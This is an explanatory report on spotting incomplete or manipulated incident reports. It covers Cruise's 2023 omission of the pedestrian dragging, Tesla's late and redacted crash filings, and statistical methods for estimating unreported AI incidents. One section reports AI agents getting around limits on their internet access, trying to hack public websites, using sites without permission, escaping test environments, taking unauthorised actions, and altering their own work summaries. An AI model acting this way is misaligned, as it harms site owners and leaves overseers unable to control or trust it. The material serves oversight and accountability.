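A 45-second video showing the dragging was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone to it until 6:28. At 3:45, an engineer working from other data posted in a chat channel with 77 members that the car appeared to have moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6:00 meeting of more than 100 people. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and decided not to change the public statement. Press staff kept giving reporters the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon.

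At 9:05, a team met to prepare for a briefing with NHTSA. According to notes of the meeting, a deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. The team planned to play the video and wait for questions. The briefing began at 10:30, and the engineer played the video from home over a bad connection. The video kept freezing or going blank, and at least two people recalled that he once paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Afterwards, a Cruise lawyer who had attended told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and that he expected NHTSA to have questions once it received the full version.

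Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30, again without mentioning the dragging. At the same time, a paralegal circulated a draft of the written report that NHTSA required within a day. He later said that he hadn't known about the dragging, but two of the three people who received his draft had: the deputy general counsel and the lawyer who had seen the video fail. One revision changed "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting" her, but nobody discussed adding the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. and filed the report at 2:37.

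At 3:30, Cruise showed the video to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, and this time it played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. Cruise's staff were also asked whether it had moved with the woman underneath, and they said yes.

### Applying the five steps to Cruise

The timeline shows that Cruise filed its report almost eleven hours after the engineer's message. The records also contain small conflicts. The law firm's report puts the briefing of the mayor's office at 9:05 a.m. in one place and 10:05 in another. It dates Cruise's ten-day report to 10 October, while NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the 2024 settlement between the agency and the company, gives 11 October. Neither conflict changes the overall account here, but it's still better to record both dates than to pick one without saying so, since a single day can decide whether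 a company met a deadline.

The form asked for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they took this to mean the collision itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the word "post-crash". The employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, and who was on holiday at the time, thought the dragging belonged in the report. A reader applying the second step would therefore find that the report omits a required fact, the dragging, whatever the reason.

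Outside records could have exposed the gap. One of Cruise's engineers pointed out that anyone who had seen the car's position before the impact could compare it with social media footage of where the car ended up and see that it had moved. But outside records can also mislead. In its statement that morning, the fire department said rescuers had found a woman pinned beneath an autonomous vehicle and did not mention the Nissan. A reader who trusted that statement over the company's account would have got the cause of the crash wrong.

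Handing over the evidence also isn't enough, because reviewers may miss what it shows. Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) cites two people familiar with the video who said the dragging was easy to miss. Two Cruise employees who first saw it at the 3:30 meeting remembered it differently. One called the movement very obvious and the other compared seeing it to a jolt of lightning, but they had a clear picture and officials who were asking about it. Anyone checking a report against a video should watch it to the end while following the written narrative.

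Comparing what Cruise told different audiences is the most revealing step.

| Audience | Date | What Cruise provided | Did it disclose the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporters | 3 October | A 21-second video and a statement that the car stopped immediately | No, and the statement was false |
| NHTSA, briefing | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | A spoken summary and a video that failed | No |
| California DMV | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | A spoken summary and a video | Not in words; the two sides dispute what the video showed |
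| NHTSA, upload | 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | The full video | Visible but not described |
| NHTSA, one-day report | 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | A written narrative | No |
| City officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, several times | Yes, when officials asked |
| NHTSA, ten-day report | 10 or 11 October | The same narrative, with a statement that there were no updates | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission | 19 October | Written answers and the full video | Visible; the text mentions only pulling out of the lane |
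| NHTSA, updated report | 3 November | A revised narrative | Yes |

An agency that looked only at its own row could have kept believing that the car had stopped and stayed put. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which shows why authorities should compare their information. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

The ten-day report may have left out the dragging by mistake, though it looks like a second attempt to hide it. The paralegal had asked three colleagues for updates on the incident, in particular on the pedestrian's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her condition, but the paralegal took it to mean there were no updates at all. He checked Cruise's incident database, saw nothing new, and filed the old narrative again. Company policy did not require anyone to review the report.

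The last step is to ask whom the omission helped. Cruise's written narrative described how the Nissan had sent the pedestrian into the car's path, which supported the company's point that a human driver had caused the accident, but it left out the part that Cruise's own software had caused. Cruise later reviewed all its past crash reports and amended four others, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries, to add details about the role or performance of the automated system. A reader with many reports from one company can check whether they tend to omit the same kind of fact. Careless omissions should be of many kinds, so if the missing fact is nearly always about the company's product, carelessness alone is a poor explanation. A company habit of describing collisions and ignoring the software could still explain the pattern, and Cruise may well have had that habit.

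### No proof of intent, then an admission

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did "not establish" that Cruise's employees had sought to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

The law firm reasonably doubted that Cruise had planned to hide the dragging, because Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the defective report and showed it to city officials an hour after. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a mistaken belief that the video would be enough to explain what happened. It had also heard that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging, but it reasoned that their relief didn't prove there had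 been a plan.

The investigation had limits, some of which the firm disclosed. It interviewed none of the regulators, and several contractors who had been at the scene declined to talk or did not reply. The firm's clients were Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM). *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) describes publication of the report as a crucial step towards getting the cars back on the road. Both Welch and a Reuters story carried by Autoblog reported that the firm had concluded Cruise did not mean to deceive, which is stronger than its actual finding that the evidence did not establish deceit. The Reuters story also quoted Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, who called it "egregious" that Cruise had not corrected the public's impression until the company was caught.

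A company's admission against its own interest usually deserves more weight than a finding it paid for, and Cruise made this one after an investigation by the FBI and the transport department's inspector general. But companies also make admissions to avoid a trial. The U.S. Attorney's Office agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise paid its fine, cooperated, and ran a compliance programme with annual reports. No court tested the evidence, and the office did not say in its announcement whose intent it was.

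The two conclusions can both be partly right. The charge covers an intent to "influence" an investigation, which is broader than a plan to conceal the dragging from every regulator. People at Cruise may have had no such plan but still preferred a written report that kept attention on the Nissan. That reading fits the messages and the times better than an elaborate cover-up or pure confusion.

In other cases too, a company-commissioned investigation is useful mainly for its facts. Many of the times and messages that Quinn Emanuel published embarrassed its clients, which is a reason to trust that evidence. The firm's judgement about motive deserves more caution.

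### Late and redacted crash reports

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA show two other warning signs, lateness and redaction. NHTSA (2025) noted when it opened its audit that Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection fault. That could explain the batch, since fixing the fault would release the backlog all at once. It explains the rolling reports less well, unless the fault was intermittent or staff were working through old records by hand.

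A better test would compare the late reports with those filed on time. If a fault delayed reports at random, the crashes reported late should be about as serious as the rest. The fault would be a less convincing explanation if the worst crashes were reported late more often, or if late reports tended to arrive just after a product launch. The worst crashes could still be reported late for an innocent reason, because a violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data.

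NHTSA has the power to check Tesla's explanation, and it sent the company a formal information request in a letter of 10 October 2025 as part of the audit (NHTSA, 2025). The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome since, so the explanation remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

Redaction is a separate matter because it usually hides facts from the public, not from the regulator. Tesla used to ask NHTSA to withhold parts of its robotaxi crash reports as confidential business information, but the narratives became readable in May 2026. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin, Texas, in which a remote human operator was driving. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in the other, hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour.

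Those details clear Tesla's automated system of blame for the two collisions, but they also show that the robotaxis sometimes needed a human driver. The redactions had prevented outsiders from telling a software failure from a human one, so anyone who blamed the software for every redacted incident would have been wrong at least twice. Other narratives described clipped mirrors and a dog that ran into the road and survived, so the redactions had not hidden a series of disasters, at least in the cases that reporters picked out.

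More recent reports are easier to read but still limited. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry of incidents, reproduces a narrative from September 2026. A robotaxi in Dallas with two riders drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and one customer "alleged they sought medical care". The entry's title classes this as a crash with a fixed object, which few people would guess meant a pothole, so it helps to compare the narrative with the category. The entry also gives only the month of the crash, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a company met a five-day deadline.

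### How much a warning sign is worth

Honest companies also file late, leave fields blank and ask for redactions. The more common a warning sign is among honest reports, the less it should raise suspicion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the increase.

Suppose filers have manipulated 5% of incident reports, and a check flags 80% of the manipulated reports and 10% of the honest ones, where "honest" includes reports with innocent mistakes and lawful omissions. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 reports, 50 are manipulated and 950 are honest. The check flags 40 of the 50 and 95 of the 950, so only 40 of the 135 flagged reports, or about 30%, are manipulated. Most flags are false alarms because honest reports far outnumber manipulated ones.

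Next, we run a second check with the same error rates on the same reports, assuming for now that it is independent of the first.

| Result | Manipulated reports | Honest reports | Chance of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check flags it | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both checks flag it | 32 | 9.5 | 77% |
| First check flags it, second does not | 8 | 85.5 | 9% |
| First check does not flag it | 10 | 855 | 1% |

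Odds make this calculation quicker. The starting odds of manipulation are 1 to 19. A flag is eight times as likely on a manipulated report as on an honest one (80% against 10%), so each independent flag multiplies the odds by eight. One flag makes them 8 to 19, and two make them 64 to 19.

The results depend heavily on the assumed share of manipulated reports, and just as much on the false-alarm rate. If only 1% of reports are manipulated, one flag raises the chance of manipulation to about 7%, and two raise it to about 39%. Dan Luu, who published a summary of the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that Cruise's behaviour is normal in the technology industry and probably more open than at most large companies. This could mean that honest companies often leave out awkward details without thinking, in which case the false-alarm rate could be far above 10%. At 40%, a flag would raise the chance of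 manipulation from 5% to only about 10%. It could also mean that companies often shape their accounts on purpose, in which case 5% is too low a starting figure and a flagged report is more likely to have been manipulated.

### Why two flags often count as one

The 77% figure depends on the two checks being independent. Honest reports that fail the first check must be no more likely than other honest reports to fail the second, and the same must hold for manipulated reports. This is rarely true. A company with a poor data system will tend to both file late and leave fields blank, and a rushed employee will make several mistakes in one report.

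Suppose that, of the reports that fail the first check, half of the honest ones and 90% of the manipulated ones also fail the second. Then 36 manipulated reports and 47.5 honest ones fail both checks, and the chance that a report failing both was manipulated is 43% instead of 77%. If the second check always repeats the result of the first, it adds nothing.

Cruise's ten-day report came close to that. If the paralegal's account is right, the report omitted the dragging because he had copied the first narrative, so the second omission adds almost no evidence of intent. The "complete stop" line is better evidence, because different people were responsible for it and senior leaders had discussed whether to change the public statement. Even so, it shows a choice about what to tell the press, and the head of communications thought Cruise owed reporters less than it owed regulators.

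It helps to choose checks that an honest report would fail for different reasons. A broken database may cause both a late filing and an empty field, but it probably would not cause a contradiction between the narrative and a bystander's video.

### What proof of intent adds

Evidence of intent can be much stronger than a warning sign, because honest filers almost never produce it. Suppose investigators find a message telling a colleague to keep an important fact out of the report, and such messages turn up in 20% of manipulated cases and 0.1% of honest ones. Finding one multiplies the odds of manipulation by 200, which raises the chance from 5% to 91%. Finding none lowers it only to about 4%, since most people who manipulate a report don't write down that they are doing it. Finding none is stronger evidence of honesty after a search as large as Quinn Emanuel's, but it still can't rule out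 intent.

Messages also need interpretation. Around the time of the DMV's suspension order, a Cruise lawyer drafted an answer for staff who wanted to know why the report had left out the second movement. The draft, which Cruise never used, said that Cruise had already shown NHTSA the full video at the meeting. But on the day of the meeting, he had written that the video had cut out. He might have been misleading his colleagues, or he might have confused the meeting with the upload that followed it.

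A regulator often doesn't need to settle whether a company meant to deceive it. NHTSA's settlement with Cruise imposed a $1.5 million penalty, extra reporting for at least two years and regular meetings with the agency. NHTSA asserted that Cruise had known about the dragging when it filed, but the settlement contains no finding that Cruise meant to deceive. The Public Utilities Commission separately fined Cruise $112,500, according to SFist's *Feds issue consent order to Cruise with $1.5 million penalty* (2024). The criminal case, which depended on intent, brought a $500,000 fine. Cruise therefore paid NHTSA three times as much for incomplete reports as it paid in the criminal case, where it admitted the intent behind one of those reports. All three penalties were small for a company that investors had valued at around $30 billion in 2021.

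A reader needs much less evidence to call a report incomplete and ask for a correction than to call it manipulated. Keeping the two claims separate also makes it easier for an honest company to cooperate, because it can fix a gap without admitting to any wrongdoing.

### Hearing the filer first

The filer should have a chance to answer before anyone makes the stronger claim. Only Cruise could have explained the misunderstanding behind its ten-day report. Outsiders could see only that the company knew about the dragging and had told its regulator for a second time that there was nothing to add.

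Regulators' memories can also be wrong. The DMV maintained that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said the company had played the full version, and a forensic examination of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Employees recalled that when Cruise showed the DMV a different video ten days later, an official asked what had happened to the nine-camera view from the earlier meeting. The full video had nine camera views, so the DMV may have seen more of it than its staff remembered, or the connection may have failed at the crucial moment. In a similar dispute, a Public Utilities Commission analyst stated under oath that a Cruise employee had not offered to show her the video. He said he had, and a colleague's comment from 10 October, before the dispute began, supports him.

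Anyone questioning a report should specify the exact discrepancy and ask the company for dated records that would explain it: the alert that first revealed the event, the drafts of the report, and the names of the people who approved it. Those with the legal power should order the company to preserve these records before telling it what looks wrong, because a dishonest company could otherwise alter them. The request should also set a deadline, so that the company can't delay a needed correction by being slow to respond. A journalist or buyer without legal power can still publish the discrepancy alongside the company's answer, without claiming to know what caused it.

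## Estimating what was never reported

The checks described so far only work on reports that were filed. When nobody files one, a regulator or researcher has to use other evidence to estimate what is missing. The four main methods are to match official filings against an outside record, infer a hidden total from the overlap of two lists, compare reporting rates, and look for figures that cluster on the safe side of a threshold. The first three measure under-reporting, but they don't by themselves show whether a company hid an event, never noticed it, or was allowed by the rules not to report it.

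### Matching filings against an outside record

The most direct method is to take a list of events compiled by someone other than the company and look for each one in the company's filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) did this for US securities filings in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They used the AI Incident Database as the outside list and asked whether a reader of a company's filings would learn that the incident had happened.

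They started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to July 2026 and tried to match each to a US-listed company that had developed or used the system. They excluded 400 incidents because they couldn't identify the organisation with enough confidence, and 398 because the database named only individuals or generic actors. They also excluded 243 involving private companies, including any AI developer that had not yet listed its shares, and 41 involving foreign-listed or delisted companies. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies, 238 of them at Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft.

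For each incident, they searched the company's annual reports, quarterly reports and current reports (which announce major events as they happen) for the following 12 months, and classified the most specific passage they found.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
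| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Companies made substantive disclosures about seven of the 307 incidents, or 2.3%. The general language was often only loosely relevant. It matched both the technology and the type of harm in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one of the two in the rest. General Motors accounted for three of the seven disclosures, Meta for two, and Zillow and Tesla for one each. Two came with large losses. Zillow wrote down about $304 million when it closed its algorithm-driven business of buying and selling homes, and General Motors reported a $478 million charge for restructuring Cruise. Companies seem to tell investors about an incident mainly when it affects the accounts or ends up in a legal process, but seven cases are too few to test that properly, or to show whether companies disclose severe incidents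 more often than minor ones.

The main result changed little when Chincholikar and Chawla varied their main analysis, which they had fixed in advance. The undisclosed share was lowest, at 92.5%, when they removed the five companies with the most incidents, and highest, at 99.0%, when they searched only six months of filings. Searching 24 months instead of 12 made no difference. A second coder independently matched 80 incidents to companies and agreed on 82.5% of them. The sample deliberately included the hardest cases, and none of the disagreements involved a disclosed incident.

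The category for legal consequences was much less reliable. The second coder classified all three of its incidents differently, so there could be as few as five substantive disclosures. The researchers also read every relevant filing for 40 of the supposedly undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures. A sample of 40 can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%, which would mean around 20 more disclosures among the 300. Even then, about nine in ten incidents would be absent from the filings.

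Chincholikar and Chawla warn that this silence does not show a breach of the law. Under securities law, the test is whether an event matters to investors, and an entry in the AI Incident Database doesn't establish that it does. No general US rule required companies to report AI incidents during the period. In 22 of the 307 cases, the company had only hosted somebody else's system or been mentioned in the story. The researchers also didn't search earnings calls, press releases or company websites, so an incident they count as undisclosed may have been public knowledge. Their figure will be most useful as a baseline. If a future rule requires companies to disclose AI incidents to investors and the share hardly changes, that will be much better evidence of non-compliance than the present silence.

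Matching works only if the outside record is accurate and researchers can link each event to the right company. It also finds only events that somebody outside the company noticed, so a failure that stayed inside is missing from both sides of the comparison.

### Records that developers don't control

AI agents that use the internet leave traces on other people's servers, and some of those traces are public. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), an investigation for the AI oversight lab Transluce, examined the records of a security service that scans web addresses. Agents had been using the service to get around limits on their own internet access. The records contained tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents. The activity went back to at least 6 March 2026, about two months before any incident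 then known, and there were weaker signs of it from November 2025.

On three occasions in May and June, agents that had failed to get data from a public website by normal means tried to hack it. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded. Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to tie two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own. That is good circumstantial evidence, but weaker than a log from OpenAI would be. A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from a Portuguese web archive and reported two more failed attempts, against a US Department of Education site and Canada's national archives.

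Others also found gaps in reporting. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about its agents taking over the site as a message board. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that six independent investigations and data reviewed by Reuters pointed to more than 10 other websites where OpenAI's agents had communicated without permission. A researcher at CivAI, a Californian non-profit, counted 18. Much of this activity was closer to spam than to hacking, so OpenAI may have thought some of it too trivial to announce.

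A company that says nothing in public may still have told the victim. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, and that OpenAI notified the agency responsible on 10 September. That was 84 days after the event and 13 days before the Australian prime minister made the intrusions public. Anyone checking OpenAI's public statements for the incident during those 13 days would have recorded it as unreported.

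Users' posts are another outside record. *Scheming in the wild* collected about 3.4 million posts from X between October 2025 and March 2026, and used language models to pick out credible evidence of AI systems deceiving people or defying instructions. It found 698 distinct incidents, only a small fraction of which were in the AI Incident Database. Reporters tend to cover deaths and human stories, and few would write about a coding agent that deleted someone's files.

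The total of 698 depends heavily on the cut-off the researchers chose. The model scored each post from 0 to 9, and they counted scores of 5 or more. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cut-off of 6 would have left 182. The gap in the database would be large at either cut-off. Some screenshots may also be fake, despite the filtering.

### Using the overlap of two lists

Matching counts the events missing from one list. To estimate how many are missing from both, researchers can borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. The share of marked fish in a later catch is roughly the fraction of all the fish that they caught the first time.

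Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 12 are on both. List A therefore has 12 of the 30 incidents on list B, or 40%. If it also has 40% of all incidents, the total is 40 / 0.4 = 100. In general,

*N* = *n*<sub>A</sub> × *n*<sub>B</sub> / *m*,

where *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of incidents on both. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different incidents, so an estimated 42 are on neither. With only 12 matches, the estimate is rough: a 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 65 to 130.

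The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on list A doesn't change an incident's chance of being on list B. There are 28 incidents on list A alone and 18 on list B alone. If being on list A multiplies an incident's odds of being on list B by *k*, the number on neither list is *k* × 28 × 18 / 12, or 42*k*.

| *k* | On neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 |
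| 1 (independent) | 42 | 100 |
| 2 | 84 | 142 |
| 3 | 126 | 184 |

A researcher can't estimate *k* from the two lists alone. A third list helps, but the researcher still has to assume something about how the three are related. For AI incidents, *k* is probably well above 1 if both lists come from the news, as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor do. In that case, the simple estimate is best read as a minimum. But the estimate can be too high if volunteers don't submit incidents that a company has already announced, because the overlap between the lists will then be too small.

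Lists can be dependent even when their compilers never look at each other's work. Suppose there are 30 dramatic incidents and 150 dull ones, and list A has 20 of each kind while list B has 15 of each. If the lists are independent within each kind, they share 10 dramatic incidents and 2 dull ones. The totals are again 40, 30 and 12, so the formula again gives 100, but the real number is 180. The estimate is too low because dramatic incidents are more likely to get onto both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. Estimating each kind separately gives the right answer, 30 + 150, although in practice an estimate based on only two matches is unreliable.

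Matching errors also distort the estimate. If a researcher overlooks 3 of the 12 matches because the lists describe the same event differently, the estimate rises from 100 to 133. Fake incidents inflate it too, since they will rarely appear on both lists. The method can't count events that had no chance of getting onto either list, such as a break-in that neither the developer nor the victim noticed.

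A regulator would do better to compare companies' own reports with a list built from server logs than to compare two news databases. It should also record whether a company reported an event only after an outsider asked about it. Such reports increase the overlap between the two lists without reflecting how completely the company normally reports, so the estimate of unreported events would be too low.

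### Comparing reporting rates

Companies that run similar systems on a similar scale should have roughly the same number of incidents. Suppose two robotaxi companies each drive 10 million miles in the same city. Both report three crashes with serious injuries, but one reports 60 minor crashes and the other 20. Serious crashes are hard to hide, so the equal numbers suggest that the cars are about equally safe, and the second company's low count of minor crashes is worth auditing. The low count isn't proof of underreporting, partly because three serious crashes are very few, and partly because the second company's cars might be better at parking.

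This is harder to do with AI developers because test conditions differ so much. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, in experiments where escaping was the only way to solve the task. The UK AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, but it had deliberately left internet access on and some safeguards off, so the two percentages can't be compared. The institute's results for different models are easier to compare because the same body ran the tests. For example, *Deviant Machines* records 17 such actions in 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5 and 2 in 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the developers' own reports showed the opposite pattern under similar conditions, that would be a reason to investigate.

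Another option is to compare the same companies before and after a rule change. If reports triple when a reporting duty begins, while the companies drive as many miles or run as many tests as before, they probably reported no more than a third of such events earlier. This assumes that nothing else changed at the same time, so a comparison group not covered by the new rule helps. The definitions must also match. NHTSA raised its crash-reporting thresholds in June 2025, so a fair comparison would recount the earlier crashes under the later thresholds.

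The best-known estimate of this kind comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, collapsed in 2002 after Enron's fraud came to light. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to look hard for old problems. Regulators, investors and the press also watched these companies closely. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales looked at frauds that had begun before the collapse and compared those exposed at Andersen's former clients with those exposed at other companies.

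Suppose, using made-up figures, that investigators expose fraud at 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of Andersen's former clients. If both groups were equally likely to have committed fraud, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed all of theirs, the chance of detection in normal times is 3/9, or one third. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also estimated one third from the real data. They estimated that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 14%.

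The extra scrutiny surely didn't expose everything, so the true detection probability (the chance that a given act of manipulation is found out) should be below a third. The estimate could instead be too low if Andersen's clients were unusually dishonest, since more fraud would then have surfaced there even without the extra scrutiny. But Dyck, Morse and Zingales cite evidence that its clients were much like other companies. Their figure is for securities fraud, and there's no good reason to assume it also holds for AI incidents.

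The method carries over because a more thorough search of the same records shows how well the earlier search worked. Anthropic's first search found three of the four known break-ins, so it caught at most 75%. *Deviant Machines* gives two more examples. Hugging Face's first automated scan after the July attack found only a quarter of the stolen passwords and other secrets that a fuller analysis later recovered. OpenAI's monitoring covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its published cases. If those samples were typical, there were about five times as many instances of the behaviour as the monitoring could have seen. A company can report only the events it notices, so its detection rate sets an upper limit on its reporting rate.

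### Clusters on the safe side of a threshold

A threshold gives companies a reason to adjust a figure slightly. If nobody is doing that, the number of cases should change smoothly across the threshold. An unusually high number of cases just on the safe side, with a dip just on the other, suggests that somebody is adjusting the figures.

In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have reported a small loss had adjusted their accounts to show a profit.

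NHTSA's rule for fully automated cars would allow a similar test, because companies no longer have to report minor crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. Those crashes won't be in NHTSA's files, so an investigator would need the company's repair estimates. Suppose 40 estimates fall between $900 and $1,100. If about half should fall on each side of $1,000, chance alone would put 30 or more below it only about once in a thousand times. The investigator could then compare the estimates with the final repair bills. If repairs estimated at just under $1,000 keep costing $1,500, while other estimates are about right, innocent explanations become hard to believe.

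Some clusters have innocent causes. A garage may charge $950 for a standard repair, and people who have 15 days to file a report will often file it on the fifteenth. A company may also change what it does instead of what it reports. A developer that stops training a model just short of 10²⁶ operations stays outside California's definition of a frontier developer without misreporting anything. Researchers can also create a cluster themselves. Cindy Durtschi and Peter Easton argued in 2005 that much of the break in the profit figures came from how researchers had scaled the data and chosen their samples.

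The method also needs many cases, so it suits car crashes better than frontier AI incidents. It detects only small adjustments, because someone who records $5,000 of damage as $300 doesn't add to the cluster of reports at the threshold.

### A few published cases and tens of thousands under investigation

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six cases from the previous six months. Ten days later, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Dividing one number by the other does not by itself show that the companies had disclosed almost nothing.

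The two numbers count different things. Mills, whose figure comes from unnamed sources, says the larger one includes failed as well as successful attempts, and tests as well as real use. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have caused real-world harm. Developers also conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small failure rate produces a large count. At 1.5%, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents.

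A published case, however, can cover many events. ITPro reported that one of OpenAI's six cases involved 27 occasions on which a model had altered summaries used to continue its work. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and could count as one incident or hundreds.

A fair disclosure rate would need to count reported incidents and total incidents in the same unit and with the same threshold. For example, it could be the share of cases in which an agent accessed an outside organisation's computer without permission that the developer reported. Nobody outside the companies can calculate that yet, but the larger figure does show that the published cases are a small selection.

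### When more reports are good news

The number of reports depends on how many incidents happen, how many of them people notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose a company has 200 incidents in one year and reports 25% of them, or 50. The next year it improves its monitoring and encourages staff to speak up. It has 150 incidents and reports 60% of them, or 90. Reports have risen by 80% even though incidents have fallen by 25%.

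Publicity can have a similar effect. After a widely reported incident or lawsuit, people recognise problems they would previously have ignored, and they know where to report them. This stimulated reporting makes the record more complete, but it can look like a sudden decline in safety.

*Scheming in the wild* examines whether growing interest in the subject could explain the rise in reports. The number of credible incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that the study's software flagged as possible reports of scheming rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general by 1.3. Growing interest alone would probably have raised all three by similar amounts, so something else probably contributed. The models may have behaved worse, but several companies also released new agents in those months, and more people were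 using them. Users may also have become better at documenting what they saw. The paper acknowledges that its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Dates and the mix of reports can help distinguish a rise in incidents from a rise in reporting. Many of the agent incidents that became public in September 2026 had happened between March and July, so a chart by publication date shows a spike in September, while a chart by event date shows one in the spring and early summer. If minor incidents and near misses rise while serious harm per mile or per test run stays flat, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If serious harm rises too, better reporting probably doesn't explain all of the increase.

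A regulator or buyer who ranks companies by their number of reports will penalise the ones that search hardest, and the others will learn to search less. A fairer measure is the number of incidents divided by the number of records searched. A company that reports three incidents after searching 100,000 test runs gives outsiders a rate they can compare with later searches by the same method.

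## Screening reports and votes from outsiders with a stake

The distortions covered so far mostly make a company's record look better than it is, but rivals, litigants, campaigners and people seeking rewards can make it look worse, or hide a real problem among false ones.

There is very little direct evidence of outsiders manipulating an AI incident database. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers could file spurious reports to distract regulators from real incidents, and that AI agents will get better at making such reports convincing. *Beyond Predictable Paths* describes two subtler abuses. An attacker might break into a rival's system so that the rival has to file a report, then learn trade secrets from that report. An attacker might also file fake reports under many names to work out a competitor's details from published aggregate statistics.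 For example, if a regulator publishes the average loss across 12 reports, someone who filed 11 of them can calculate the loss in the twelfth.

Neither paper documents a case of outsiders with a stake submitting manipulated reports or votes. The false tip that Anthropic's model sent to Philadelphia police shows that an AI agent can file a report that looks convincing, but nobody meant it to deceive. Better evidence comes from drug and device safety databases, which have decades of reports, and from software projects and public leaderboards.

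### What lawsuits did to drug-safety reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called FAERS. Doctors, patients and lawyers can all file reports. Researchers use the reporting odds ratio to find drugs whose reports mention a particular harm unusually often. This is the odds that a report on the drug mentions the harm, divided by the same odds for reports on all other drugs. A ratio of 1 means that reports on the drug mention the harm as often as reports on other drugs do.

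*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) calculated the ratio for tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV drug, and the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. The ratio was 157.9 using everyone's reports and 6.33 using only health professionals' reports. Patients in the US had brought a mass lawsuit over bone and kidney injuries from the drug, and lawyers had filed 5,937 of the 7,027 reports of this harm (84.5%), while health professionals had filed 148. In the Canadian and Japanese databases, which show less lawyer-driven reporting, the ratios were also far lower than 157.9, at 6.24 and 10.5, though they rest on only three and 18 cases.

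The lawyers did not necessarily invent cases. Patients with real bone damage may have come forward because of the lawsuit, while patients on other drugs had no such prompt. This stimulated reporting can distort a comparison even if every report is true.

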